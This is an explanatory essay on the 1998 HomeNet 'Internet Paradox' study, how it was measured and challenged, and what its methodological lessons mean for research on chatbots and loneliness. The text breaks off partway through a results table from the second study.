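# What the early internet loneliness findings teach research on chatbots and wellbeing

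## The two bodies of research and the question they share

Psychologists and computer scientists have studied since the mid-1990s whether going online makes people lonelier, and more recently they have begun to ask the same about chatbots. The internet research had an early and well-known reversal. In 1995 and 1996, a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families computers and internet access and tracked how they fared. *HomeNet* (Kraut, Scherlis and colleagues, 1996) described the first five months of the study. *Internet paradox* (Robert Kraut and five co-authors, 1998) covered 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. Greater internet use was associated with less talk inside the family, a shrinking social circle, and rising loneliness and depression. The team called this a paradox because these people used the internet heavily to communicate, and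 communication usually does people good.

In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), Kraut and a partly new group of colleagues reported that most of the harmful effects had faded among the HomeNet families. They also reported that a newer sample mostly benefited from the internet, though introverts and people with little social support did worse.

The chatbot research is newer, and its findings are mixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, list studies in which chatbots eased loneliness or helped people feel heard, and others that link chatbot use to more loneliness and less contact with people offline. Some results are null. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that two weeks without AI assistants made people slightly less lonely but had no detectable effect on mood or broader wellbeing.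 The overview in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the long-term effects on mental health as unclear. Kraut said much the same about the internet in Carnegie Mellon News (2001), cautioning that research had "not yet led to consensus" on how online social life affects people.

Kraut, who was lead author on the 1998 paper, is also the most direct link between the two literatures. He co-authored both of those 2026 chatbot studies and *The Rise of AI Companions*, a survey of chatbot users by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Some of the old hypotheses also reappear in the newer work. Those two chatbot studies both cite the 1998 article when they discuss displacement, the loss of human contact because a technology takes up the time for it or serves its function.

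The chatbot findings will not necessarily reverse as the internet findings did. The internet of 1995 carried messages between people, whereas a chatbot writes the replies itself. Earlier technologies changed how people connect, and chatbots also change whom they connect with, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey. The 2002 revision is more useful for spotting possible errors in chatbot research than for predicting its results, and those errors can hide a real harm as easily as they can produce a false one.

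### What loneliness is and how researchers score it

The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) gives a typical definition of loneliness: the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and the ones they have. Social isolation, by contrast, is an objective lack of connections. Someone who sees one friend a week and wants no more company is fairly isolated but not lonely, while a student in a crowded dormitory can be very lonely.

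The gap matters more for some relationships than for others. *Is loneliness the same as being alone?* (2012) reports that, among American high school students, the gap between how many close friends they wanted and how many they had was related to their loneliness, even after controlling for the number they had. The researchers found no support for the theory using measures other than close friendship. Studies therefore need to measure loneliness directly, because counts of contacts or hours spent in company are poor substitutes. A technology could reduce the time people spend together without making anyone lonelier, or leave that time unchanged and still change how people feel about their friendships.

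Most of them measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire named after the University of California, Los Angeles. The HomeNet team used it in the 1990s and Zhao and colleagues used a later version in 2026, so the two literatures partly share a measure. Respondents read statements about their connection to others and mark how often they have felt that way. UCLA's page for the scale includes the statement "I lack companionship", with answers from 1 for never to 4 for often.

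The current full version has twenty items. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* reports that nine of them describe the opposite of loneliness, such as feeling in tune with other people. Researchers reverse the scores on those nine, so that "often" counts as 1 and "never" as 4, then add up all the items for a total between 20 and 80. There is no standard score above which a person counts as lonely, according to *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students*, though individual research groups pick their own cut-offs.

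Loneliness scores are fairly stable. Russell (1996), in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, reported that people's scores on two tests taken a year apart correlated at 0.73 (1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else). A person's score at the start of a study is therefore a good guide to their score at the end, whatever technology they took up in between. Any effect of the internet or a chatbot has to appear as a difference from what the starting score predicts.

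There are also short versions for telephone surveys and other large studies. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Canadian study, used three questions with three possible answers each, for totals from 3 to 9. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a Japanese survey, used the same three questions with four possible answers each, for totals from 3 to 12. Scores on these two forms and the twenty-item version are not comparable, because a fall of one point means something different on each.

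### Effect sizes in standard deviations

To get round this, researchers usually state effects in standard deviation (SD) units. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. An effect in SD units is the change in points divided by the standard deviation.

In *The Effect of Loneliness on Social Networking Sites Use*, a sample of students scored an average of 40.39 on the twenty-item scale, with a standard deviation of 10.8. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds of such students would score between roughly 30 and 51. A technology that lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD, the size of the effect in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, would lower these students' scores by 0.10 × 10.8, or about 1.1 points on a scale that runs from 20 to 80. That is about the same as changing one of the twenty answers by one step, say from "sometimes" to "rarely".

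If we drew one person at random from each group, the person from the group with the lower average loneliness would be the less lonely of the two about 53 times in 100. This assumes a difference of 0.10 SD and, again, bell curves. With no difference between the groups, it would be 50 times in 100.

That effect is small, but it is an average. An average of one point could mean that everyone shifts by one point, or that nine people in ten don't change while the tenth shifts by ten points, which that person would notice.

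Studies that follow people without running an experiment often report a standardised coefficient, β, instead. When both use and loneliness are in SD units, a β of 0.10 means that people whose use was one standard deviation higher tended to score 0.10 SD higher on loneliness, after the researchers adjusted for the other variables in their model. The unit is the same as in a trial, but these people chose their own level of use, so the coefficient does not by itself show that the technology caused the difference.

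### What it means to say that a technology causes loneliness

The causal effect of a chatbot on a person's loneliness is the difference between how lonely that person would be with the chatbot and how lonely they would be over the same period without it. In the usual notation, the effect is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, where $Y_i(1)$ is person $i$'s loneliness with the chatbot and $Y_i(0)$ is their loneliness without it.

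If a woman spent last year talking to a chatbot, researchers can measure how lonely she was that year, but not how lonely she would have been otherwise. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Lonati, Lalive and Efferson (2024) stress in *Identifying culture as cause* that neither a larger sample nor cleverer statistics can recover the missing outcome for any individual. Researchers can sometimes recover the average effect across many people. To do so, they need a comparison group of people who did not get the treatment, or who got a different one, to show what would have happened anyway.

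A comparison group is useful only if its members resemble the treated people in the ways that affect the outcome. Lonati and colleagues give the example of a headache pill that cures only mild headaches. If only people with headaches take it, a survey will find some headaches among those who took it and none among those who didn't, and a careless reader would conclude that the pill causes headaches.

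The same thing can happen with loneliness. The figures in this table are invented, and they use the 20 to 80 scale.

| | Average loneliness with a chatbot | Average loneliness without one |
|---|---|---|
| People who choose to use a chatbot | 44 (observed) | 46 (never observed) |
| People who choose not to | 38 (never observed) | 40 (observed) |

In this imaginary population, the chatbot helps everybody a little, lowering loneliness by 2 points in both rows. But a survey can measure only the two observed cells. Users score 44 and non-users 40 in those cells, so users are lonelier and the chatbot looks harmful. A larger survey would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

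The 4-point gap mixes the true effect with a selection effect, a difference produced by who uses a technology, joins a study or stays in it. Here, lonelier people were more likely to start using a chatbot. If sociable, contented people are the first to try a product, selection will instead make it look better for its users than it is. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) wrote in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* that much of the early internet research had this problem, because surveys that questioned people only once could not separate the effect of the internet from differences between the people who used it in different ways.

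One partial remedy is a panel study, which surveys the same people at two or more times. HomeNet was a panel study, and so is *Living with AI Companions*. If users in the invented example scored 46 before they started and 44 a year later, while non-users stayed at 40, a panel study would show that users improved by 2 points. The single survey showed only the 4-point gap between users and non-users, which looked like harm.

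Panels can still mislead. Suppose many of the users had turned to the chatbot just after a breakup, and their average would have fallen from 46 to 43 without it as they recovered. They ended the year at 44, so the chatbot left them 1 point lonelier than they would otherwise have been, yet the same panel data look like a benefit. The breakup is a confounder, something that affects both how much people use a technology and how they fare. Researchers can adjust for a confounder, for instance by comparing people who had all recently been through a breakup, but only if they have identified and measured it.

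Randomisation deals with both kinds. Researchers let chance decide who gets the treatment, so recent breakups, shyness, long working hours and other relevant factors end up spread about evenly across the groups. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025) explain in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* that this holds for unobserved factors as well as recorded ones. The balance is only approximate in any one trial and is more reliable in large groups. If the groups later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, that is good evidence of a causal effect, provided that people stick to their assignment and do not drop out unevenly.

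Those conditions are hard to meet with a popular consumer technology. Kiesler and colleagues report that when Kraut's group tried to randomise home internet access in the late 1990s, most of the households meant to go without bought access themselves. Another difficulty is that a trial that gives a chatbot to newcomers measures its effects on newcomers. Zhao and colleagues therefore randomly assigned people who already used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day.

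### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

All of this assumes that "with the technology" has a definite meaning. Lonati and colleagues illustrate the problem with another headache remedy, rest, which could mean two minutes with closed eyes or two days in bed. The effect of "resting" is unclear until someone specifies which. "Using a chatbot" is at least as vague, and the most important distinction is between companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants.

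A companion chatbot is one designed for company or used mainly for it. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. Character.AI users choose from many characters made by other users, including fictional heroes, romantic partners, mentors and therapists, or create their own by setting a name, a personality and rules of behaviour. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, mostly handles tasks and questions. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up about 77% of use, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

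Companion chatbots and assistants could affect loneliness in different ways. A companion might take the place of a friend. An assistant might only handle small requests that people used to make of each other, such as asking a relative for a recipe, or it might save them time that they then spend with friends.

In practice the two overlap, because people do not always use a product for what it is known for. When Zhang and colleagues asked 1,131 Character.AI users for their main reason for using chatbots, only 11.8% chose companionship. But 51.0% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own terms. A study that sorts people by their stated purpose will therefore count far fewer companion users than one that sorts them by how they describe the chatbot.

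## How the 1998 study reached a causal conclusion

The HomeNet team supplied participants' internet connections, so it could record how long each person spent online instead of asking them. It had also surveyed them before any of them had access at home. *Internet paradox* argued from those records and surveys that heavier use had made people lonelier and more depressed, although the team had neither randomised anyone's use nor kept a group offline for comparison.

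### Recruiting the families

The study began with 93 families in eight Pittsburgh neighbourhoods. Some had a teenager in a journalism class at one of four high schools, and others had an adult on the board of one of four community development organisations. Kraut and colleagues noted in 1996 that journalism gave teenagers from different schools something to discuss online.

*Information and Communication*, a 1999 article on the same trial by Kraut, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, reports that most of the school families got their connections in March 1995 and most of the community families in March 1996. The team recruited only households that were not yet connected, and over 90% of those it contacted agreed to take part. This removed one selection effect, since most internet users in 1995 were white professional men who had sought out the technology.

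Each family received a Macintosh computer on loan, a modem, an extra telephone line and an account for every member who wanted one. The team also offered training and a help desk staffed by college students. Of the first 157 participants, 21% had never used a computer, and families asked the project staff for help 122 times in the first six weeks. About three quarters of the participants logged in at least weekly at the start, but only about half still did by week 22.

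Of the 256 people who took the first survey, 169 (66%) took the last one. Those who stayed were richer, older and less lonely than those who left. These losses would distort a comparison between heavy and light users if staying in the study depended on both how much people used the internet and how they were faring. Kraut and colleagues mention that some participants moved out during the trial, for instance to go to college. If many of them were heavy users who were thriving, their absence would make heavy use look worse than it was. Heavy use would look better than it was if heavy users who had become miserable stopped answering surveys. The team could compare the first surveys of leavers and stayers, but could not know how lonely the leavers later became.

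### Measuring use and wellbeing

Custom software logged the time each account spent online, and the team averaged each person's weekly hours over the period between the two surveys. Kraut told the Markle Foundation, which helped fund HomeNet, that people's own reports of their internet use contained a lot of error. In the team's next study, Kiesler and colleagues found that self-reported use and logged sessions correlated at only 0.55 on one survey and 0.42 on the next.

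The logs attributed about 13.5% of sessions to the wrong family member, typically because a relative had not logged out. Such errors usually weaken an association, so they are more likely to have hidden part of a real effect than to have created a false one.

Participants filled in the first survey just before they got access and the last one 12 to 24 months later. They estimated how many minutes a day they spent talking with each member of the household, and how many people they had in their social circles. They also answered questionnaires about:

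- social support, meaning the help and comfort they felt they could get from others
- stress, measured by a checklist of daily hassles such as a car breaking down
- depression, scored from 0 to 3 on statements such as "I enjoyed life"
- loneliness, scored from 1 to 5 on three items from the UCLA Loneliness Scale.

### The regression

Kraut explained to the Markle Foundation why the team compared heavy users with light ones instead of asking people what the internet had done for them. People can describe their online conversations, but they can't easily describe what they gave up to have them. Kraut's example was keeping up by email with colleagues from an old job, which was convenient but might have taken time away from friendships at the new one.

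To make the comparison, the team used a lagged regression, a model that predicts a later outcome from use of a technology while holding the earlier level of that outcome constant. For loneliness, it has roughly this form:

$$L_{i,2} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L_{i,1} + \beta_2 \log H_i + \beta_3 E_i + \gamma D_i + \varepsilon_i$$

- $L_{i,2}$ is person $i$'s loneliness on the last survey and $L_{i,1}$ is the same person's loneliness on the first. Including $L_{i,1}$ means that the model in effect compares people who started out equally lonely.
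- $\log H_i$ is the logarithm of the person's average weekly hours online. The team took logarithms because a few people used the internet far more than everyone else. In the first 22 weeks, the most common rate was under two logins a week, but some participants had logged in almost 500 times. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten to twenty, so the heaviest users don't dominate the result.
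- $E_i$ is extraversion, or how much the person likes company. In the early months of HomeNet, sociable people tended to use the internet more, and sociability could also affect how lonely someone becomes.
- $D_i$ stands for demographic characteristics such as age, sex, race and household income. Halfway through the first 22 weeks, 62% of teenagers but only about 45% of adults were logging in each week. If teenagers were also growing lonelier for reasons of their own, a model that ignored age would blame the internet.
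- $\beta_0$ is a constant, the same for everyone. It absorbs any change that the whole sample shared.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever else affected the person's final score.

The causal conclusion depends on $\beta_2$. A positive $\beta_2$ means that, among people with the same starting loneliness, extraversion and demographics, those who spent more time online ended up lonelier. The team fitted similar models for each of its other outcomes.

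### What the team found

Researchers usually use statistical significance to judge whether a coefficient could be due to chance. A result is significant at the 5% level if, with no real association, chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Researchers call a result marginal when it narrowly misses that threshold.

| Outcome | Among people who used the internet more | Strength of the evidence |
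|---|---|---|
| Time spent talking within the family | Less | Significant |
| Social circle in the Pittsburgh area | Smaller | Significant |
| Social circle further away | Smaller | Marginal |
| Social support | No clear difference | Not significant |
| Loneliness | Higher | Significant |
| Daily stress | Higher | Marginal |
| Depression | Higher | Significant |

Four significant results out of seven, all in the unfavourable direction, are more than luck would normally produce. But lonely people are often depressed as well, and someone who talks less at home may be both, so the four results are not independent evidence. A significance test also does not rule out confounders, such as a breakup or a bad year at school.

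The null result for social support does not fit well with the study's other findings. If the internet was weakening people's close relationships, they should have felt they had fewer people to turn to. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest decline in support, but the team did not show that one had occurred.

Even the team soon blurred these distinctions in its own writing. When Kiesler and colleagues summarised the 1998 results in a table three years later, they listed the declines in distant ties and the rise in stress in the same terms as the significant findings and left out social support.

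### How large the loneliness effect was

The coefficient for loneliness was about 0.15 in standard deviation units. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.73 points on the 5-point scale, so someone whose logged use was one standard deviation above average would end the study about 0.11 points (0.15 × 0.73) lonelier than someone with average use and the same starting score. Each score was the average of three answers, so this difference is equivalent to one person in three changing one answer by one step.

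*Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace*, a New York Times report from August 1998 republished by HealthyPlace, put the effect at 0.02 points of loneliness for each weekly hour online. This roughly agrees with the 0.022 obtained by dividing 0.11 by 4.94, the standard deviation of weekly hours. The figures could not match exactly because the model used the logarithm of hours, while the newspaper gave a flat rate per hour.

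For each weekly hour of internet use, the same report gave an increase of 0.03 points on the depression scale and a loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66. The social circle figure sounds larger than the others, since it is about 4% of the circle. It also depends on people accurately counting several dozen acquaintances twice, a year or more apart.

In response to the suggestion that only internet addicts had anything to worry about, Kiesler told the Markle Foundation that the effect was "linear" and that the team had seen no sudden drop in wellbeing once people passed a certain number of hours. The model used the logarithm of hours, though, so strictly it predicted that each extra hour would matter less than the one before. Going from one hour to two would do as much harm as going from ten to twenty. If the model was right, a good part of the harm would have come from fairly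 light use.

### Why the average person became less lonely

Heavier users ended up lonelier than lighter ones, but the sample as a whole became less lonely. Average loneliness fell from 1.99 to 1.89 between the surveys, and average depression fell from 0.73 to 0.62.

This looks like a contradiction, but the averages and the coefficient measure different things. The coefficient $\beta_2$ concerns the gap between people who used the internet more and people who used it less. The fall in the average concerns everyone together, and in the regression the constant $\beta_0$ absorbs it. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone had started at the average of 1.99. The reported figures would then imply roughly the following:

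| Use of the internet (logged hours) | Loneliness at the start | Loneliness at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 1.99 | 1.78 | −0.21 |
| Average | 1.99 | 1.89 | −0.10 |
| One standard deviation above average | 1.99 | 2.00 | +0.01 |

In this simplified version, the lighter users became clearly less lonely and the heavier users stayed about the same. Only people with still higher use would have become noticeably lonelier. In the article's abstract, greater use is associated with "increases" in loneliness, which a reader could easily take to mean that the typical participant got worse. The coefficient supports the weaker claim that heavier users finished lonelier than otherwise similar people who used the internet less.

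The fall in average loneliness doesn't show that the internet did people good, because no one knows what would have happened to these families without it. Over one or two years, teenagers made new friends or left school, and adults changed jobs. Some people had probably filled in the first survey during an unusually bad month and were bound to feel better later. A student project at Stanford University came close to using the averages to argue that the internet helped. It noted that participants' social networks had grown on average, and suggested that heavy use might isolate people while internet use in itself had "the reverse effect".

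Getting online made people 0.10 points lonelier if their average loneliness would have fallen to 1.79 without the internet, but 0.10 points less lonely if it would have stayed at 1.99.

The use coefficient does not measure the effect of getting online either, because everybody in the regression had been given access. Even if $\beta_2$ were entirely causal, it would measure the effect of using the internet more once a person had it. If getting a connection had cheered up every family in the study by the same amount, through the pleasure of a new computer or an easier way to reach a son at college, $\beta_2$ would not change. The lightest users come closest to people without the internet, but they are a poor substitute because they had accepted a computer and then mostly chosen not to go online.

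The study had no comparison group that stayed offline. Kraut and colleagues had described HomeNet in their 1996 paper as "a true, pretest-posttest field experiment", but surveying the same people before and after does not supply such a group. Zinberg wrote in an October 1998 column, *Bad News From Cyberspace?*, that the researchers had dropped a control group early on because its members were bored and unwilling to continue.

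### The argument for causation

Without a comparison group, the HomeNet researchers had to argue that nothing except the internet plausibly explained why heavier users fared worse. The most obvious rival explanation was that lonely people go online more. The researchers could test this directly because they ran their first survey before anyone had home access. Neither initial loneliness nor initial depression predicted how many hours people later spent online, but hours online did predict later loneliness and depression.

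The researchers considered this ordering in time their strongest evidence. They wrote that in this case correlation does "imply causation". In a follow-up paper, which the Stanford project quotes, they said they could "make a causal claim from correlational data" because they had measured people at multiple times. Kraut told the Markle Foundation that the team could "rule out the possibility" that isolation, loneliness and depression lead people to use the internet more.

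"Rule out" was too strong, because a coefficient that does not differ significantly from zero does not prove that there is no relationship, particularly in a sample of 169. The team's 1996 paper, which covered the first 48 families over five months, had found that people who were more depressed at the outset used the internet more. That association shrank once the researchers took demographics into account, and it may have come partly from teenagers, who were by far the heaviest users. The 1996 and 1998 results do not flatly conflict, but they leave open the possibility that some people went online because they were unhappy.

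The design does deal well with other explanations that rest on lasting differences between participants. Suppose some participants had always been shy, and shy people are both lonelier and fonder of computers. Their shyness would already show in their first loneliness scores, and the regression compares them with people whose first scores were similar. The same goes for a long-standing illness or an unhappy marriage. A one-off survey could not separate any of these from the effect of the internet.

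This protection helps but is incomplete, because a stable trait can affect how people change as well as where they start. A shy eighteen-year-old and an outgoing one might be equally content while both are at school with old friends. After graduation, the outgoing one finds new friends quickly and the shy one does not. If the shy one also spends more evenings online, some of the difference between them will appear in the regression as an effect of the internet. The team controlled for extraversion, which should remove part of this error, but a short questionnaire will not measure everything that affects how easily someone makes friends.

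"Internet Paradox" names a more serious threat to its causal conclusion: something might change in a person's life during the study, such as the difficulties of adolescence, that both raises internet use and lowers wellbeing. For example, a sixteen-year-old girl might be happy when she fills in the first survey, then fall out with her friends six months later, start spending her evenings in chat rooms, and be lonely by the last survey. Her starting score would be normal, her average hours high and her final score bad. She would look like someone the internet had harmed, although the quarrel came first and the chat rooms may have comforted her.

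The regression cannot detect a case like hers because the study did not measure loneliness between the two surveys. Hours online were averaged over the whole period, so they include hours after the trouble began. The finding that initial loneliness did not predict use does not rule out her case either, since she was not lonely at the start.

How often unhappy teenagers turned to the computer is unknown, but it could easily have happened in the HomeNet sample. A child was the heaviest user in 41 of the first 48 families. These teenagers were going through one or two of the more turbulent years of their lives, and they account for much of the heavy use on which the coefficient depends. The effect was small, at 0.15 SD, so a modest number of such cases could produce a good share of it.

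The causal reading could still be right. The team had found a dose-response pattern with logged use in people who had not chosen to buy the technology, and it had not expected this result. Kiesler told the Markle Foundation that studies of email at work, including some by team members, had mostly shown positive effects. This evidence made harm from heavy use a reasonable hypothesis, better supported than most claims about the internet at the time. But it could not distinguish that hypothesis from the one about the sixteen-year-old.

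### The limits that the team stated

The 1998 article's subtitle was a question, *A social technology that reduces social involvement and psychological well-being?*, and its authors acknowledged several weaknesses. They had not drawn the families at random from the population. Kiesler and colleagues later added that the families had started out with stronger social ties than most people, at a time when few of their friends and relatives were online. They therefore had a lot of good company to lose by spending time online, where they had few people to email. Someone isolated by geography or by working nights might have gained from going online.

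The team also did not know how the harm came about. Kraut suspected convenient online contact was crowding out better contact in person. Kiesler offered a similar idea, then called it "just speculation on our part". Heavy use might also have displaced sleep or homework, or caused arguments at home about who got to use the computer. Kraut said researchers should understand the mechanism before designing solutions or recommending policies.

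The researchers also had not tried to assess the internet's overall effect. They had not examined whether it helped people at work or at school, and Kraut allowed that, "all things considered", it might be good for them. They couldn't say whether an hour online was worse than an hour of television, which many of these families might otherwise have been watching.

Asked whether the report ended the debate, Kraut said the team did not know how stable the findings were. He doubted they would be the same in a different era, with more isolated people or with different online services. One of Kiesler's questions for the next stage of the research was whether the negative effects would continue or fade as people became less enamoured of the internet.

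## How the finding was challenged and revised

Critics began to attack the 1998 study within days of its publication, mostly in newspapers and online magazines. Some named problems that the team had already dealt with in the HomeNet regression, while others found real gaps in the causal argument. The team gave its fullest answer about three years later, using a third survey of the original families and a second study planned as a true experiment. It had started collecting these data before the article appeared.

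### The objections

Caruso (1998), in *Critics Pick Apart Study on Internet and Depression*, quoted Donna Hoffman, a Vanderbilt professor who edited *Marketing Science*, as saying she would have rejected the paper. Hoffman complained that the study had no control group and had not selected its participants at random. She accepted that research can sometimes do without these safeguards, but not when it claims a causal relationship that holds in the larger population.

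Random selection helps researchers generalise from a sample to a population, but it does not help establish cause as a control group can. If the team had given computers to a random sample of Americans, it would have been just as unsure whether the internet had made the heavy users lonelier. A randomised trial in eight Pittsburgh neighbourhoods could have settled whether the internet caused loneliness there, but not whether families in rural Texas would respond the same way.

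Kraut told Caruso that the team had deliberately avoided a random sample because it wanted groups of people who already knew each other, so that it could see how contact shifted between existing relationships. The team started with a control group in 1995 but had little to offer its members for filling in questionnaires, which fits Zinberg's report that they got bored. Kraut also argued that the changes were too big to be due to chance, but this did not address Hoffman's worry that something other than the internet had caused them.

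Even a control group that stayed to the end would mostly have shown how the loneliness of Pittsburgh teenagers and their parents changed over those two years regardless of internet use. It would not have fully explained the 1998 coefficients, which compared heavy users with light ones.

Much of the criticism concerned teenagers. Scott Rosenberg noted in Salon's *Let's Get This Straight* (1998) that they spent more time online and also showed more loneliness and depression, which "could easily account" for the correlation. The objection fails in that form because the regression held both age and starting loneliness constant. A narrower worry remains, that individual teenagers may have had a bad year during the study.

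Rosenberg also objected that two surveys were too few to average out the effects of the season, the economy or personal crises. The season and the economy affect heavy and light users alike, so they would mainly change the average for both groups, not the difference between them. The same applies to the explanation, which Columbia University's *Online blues?* reports as a joke, that life in Pittsburgh may keep getting more depressing. Personal crises are a more serious problem, as the team itself had acknowledged.

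Michael Liebowitz, a Columbia psychiatrist quoted in the same article, thought the causation ran the other way: "They go on because they're depressed." The team had tested for reverse causation and found evidence against it, but the test covered only people who were already depressed when their computer arrived.

Several critics objected to the sample for reasons other than its lack of randomness. Zinberg found it suspect that anyone in 1995 did not already have a computer. Rosenberg pointed out that the participants had gone online because researchers gave them the equipment, not because they wanted something from the internet. This is a good point about whom the results apply to, because a study of people without their own reason to go online could understate what the internet does for someone who has one, such as a grandmother who buys a connection to write to her family in Australia.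 But recruiting people who were not yet online allowed the team to measure their loneliness beforehand.

Rosenberg thought the study's biggest flaw was that it lumped all uses of the internet together, treating organising a charity drive and looking at pornography as the same activity. The coefficient for total hours does average over everything people did online. According to *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, a later review by Kraut and Moira Burke, the original research did separate web browsing from email and online groups, and found harm whichever way people used the internet. But it did not separate messages to close friends from messages to strangers, and few of the participants' close friends were online.

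In 1999, *American Psychologist*, which had published the original article, printed a two-page comment by J. S. Shapiro called *Loneliness: Paradox or artifact?* Academic criticism focused on the measures of wellbeing and social involvement and on whether the sample was representative, according to *Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide*, which is about a later study called HomeNetToo and cites Shapiro in support of this summary. The criticism of the measures had some force for loneliness, which the 1998 team had scored from only three questions.

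### Studies that pointed the other way

Other researchers soon published results that did not match the 1998 finding. *In Defense of the Internet* (Shaw and Gant, 2002) cites a study by Sanders and colleagues that found no relationship between internet use and depression among high-school students. It also cites LaRose and colleagues, who could not corroborate the 1998 finding. They suspected that any depression came from the stress of being online, such as when a connection failed, and that people who felt competent with the technology were less affected.

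Shaw and Gant then ran their own study, pairing psychology students at the University of North Carolina for five online chats with an anonymous partner over roughly four to eight weeks. The researchers emailed one student in each pair harmless questions to discuss, such as what car they would buy. Among the 40 of 46 students who finished, loneliness and depression fell significantly between the first questionnaire and the last, and self-esteem and sense of social support rose.

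Shaw and Gant concluded that internet use had decreased loneliness, but their design was weaker than HomeNet's for testing this. Every student chatted, so there was no comparison group. The students may have become less lonely because they made friends on their courses over those weeks, or because they met the experimenter in person three times. A before-and-after comparison of the HomeNet families would also have suggested that the internet helped. Rejecting the 1998 result for lacking an offline comparison group would mean rejecting this one too.

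### The third survey of the original families

The HomeNet team surveyed its original participants again in February 1998, nine months after the last survey used in the 1998 article. By then, about half had been online for nearly three years and the rest for about two. Kiesler and colleagues analysed the 208 people who had completed at least two of the three surveys. This sample was larger than the 169 in the 1998 article because it could include people who had missed one survey.

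They used the same kind of lagged regression as before, once for the period from the initial survey to May 1997 and once for the following nine months.

| Outcome | 1998 article, among people who used the internet more | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Talk within the family | Less | No overall effect |
| Local social circle | Smaller | No overall effect |
| Distant social circle | Smaller | No overall effect |
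| Stress | Higher | Higher |
| Loneliness | Higher | Higher in the first period, no association in the second |
| Depression | Higher | Higher in the first period, lower in the second |

Kiesler and colleagues tested the difference between the periods directly. This test was needed because a result can be significant in one period and not in the next just because the second estimate is noisier. The change was significant at the 1% level for loneliness and at the 5% level for depression, so noise alone is an unlikely explanation for either.

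The first-year finding still stood after the follow-up, since loneliness and depression had risen with internet use in that period. Later, greater use was no longer associated with increases in loneliness, and it was associated with decreases in depression.

A null result in the second period also does not mean that people who had become lonelier recovered. The model measures change from each person's loneliness in May 1997, so it can detect only further change. Loneliness scores are stable from year to year, with a correlation of about 0.73 in Russell's data, so the early harm, if it was real, would fade slowly. If the first period had left someone 0.15 SD lonelier and the internet then had no further effect, that person would still be about 0.73 × 0.15 = 0.11 SD lonelier a year later.

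Stress was the exception and still rose with internet use. It rose somewhat more among adults than teenagers, although that difference was only marginally significant. This result would fit the LaRose group's idea about frustrating technology. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that people whose lives get busier have both more hassles and more email.

The follow-up had the same weakness as the original study, because it compared people who had chosen how much to use the internet. Suppose that some of the teenagers had gone online more during an unhappy year at school. By 1998 many would have felt better, and the link between use and loneliness would have faded even if the internet had never affected them. Kiesler and colleagues mention two other possible reasons, that the participants had gained experience and that the internet had changed. They say that a follow-up of the same people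 cannot separate these.

### The experiment that failed

The second study was already under way when the 1998 article appeared, and it included the kind of control group that Hoffman later found missing from the first. The team advertised in Pittsburgh newspapers for people who had bought a new computer or television within the past six months, and recruited 446 people aged over ten from 216 households. (The abstract of *Internet Paradox Revisited* gives 406.) Participants completed surveys in February 1998, six months later and in February 1999.

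The experiment involved only the households that had bought computers. The team offered a random half free internet service and gave the other half an equivalent $225 for taking part. If the second group had mostly stayed offline, a difference in loneliness between the groups would have been good evidence of how home internet access affects it.

After six months, 94% of the households with free service were online, compared with 84% of the others. People who had just bought a computer in 1998 generally wanted the internet, and the $225 would have helped them pay for it. So the random offer had changed whether a household was online in only about one case in ten.

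The arithmetic shows how badly this damaged the experiment. Suppose that getting online really does change loneliness by 0.15 SD. (This borrows the size of the 1998 coefficient, which strictly measured heavier use and not access.) The expected difference between the two randomised groups is that effect multiplied by the gap in access:

$$0.15 \times (0.94 - 0.84) = 0.015 \text{ SD}$$

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

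$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference to detect in SD units. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of finding a difference that exists. With everyone in one group online and everyone in the other offline, $d$ is 0.15 and the experiment needs about 700 people per group. With $d$ at 0.015 it needs about 70,000. A gap in access ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many people, because $d$ is squared.

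Researchers can rescale a diluted result by dividing the difference between the groups by the gap in access, here 0.10. If the free service affected people only by getting them online, this estimates the effect of access on the households that got it because of the offer. But the division also makes the margin of error ten times larger, so it does not make up for a small sample. The estimate would also apply only to that tenth of households, who may have been the least interested in the internet.

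Kiesler and colleagues gave up on the experiment and combined its two groups. They still had the television buyers, of whom only 28% had internet access after six months. The gap in access between television and computer buyers was far larger than the gap between the experimental groups, but families had chosen which to buy and were not randomly assigned. The team included both kinds of buyer in its regressions and adjusted for what each person's family had bought. This removes average differences between television and computer buyers, and leaves a comparison of heavier and lighter users much like the one in 1998.

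### What the second study found

Because the team could no longer use the experiment, it ran lagged regressions on the whole sample. Participants reported their own internet use because the team had automatic records only for the households with free service.

| Outcome | Coefficient for internet use | Significance level |
|---|---|---|
| Local social circle | 0.12 | 1% |
| Distant social circle | 0.15 | 1% |
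| Face-to-face contact with friends and family | 0.09 | 5% |
| Trust in people | 0.07 | 5% |
| Community involvement | 0.03 | 10% (marginal) |
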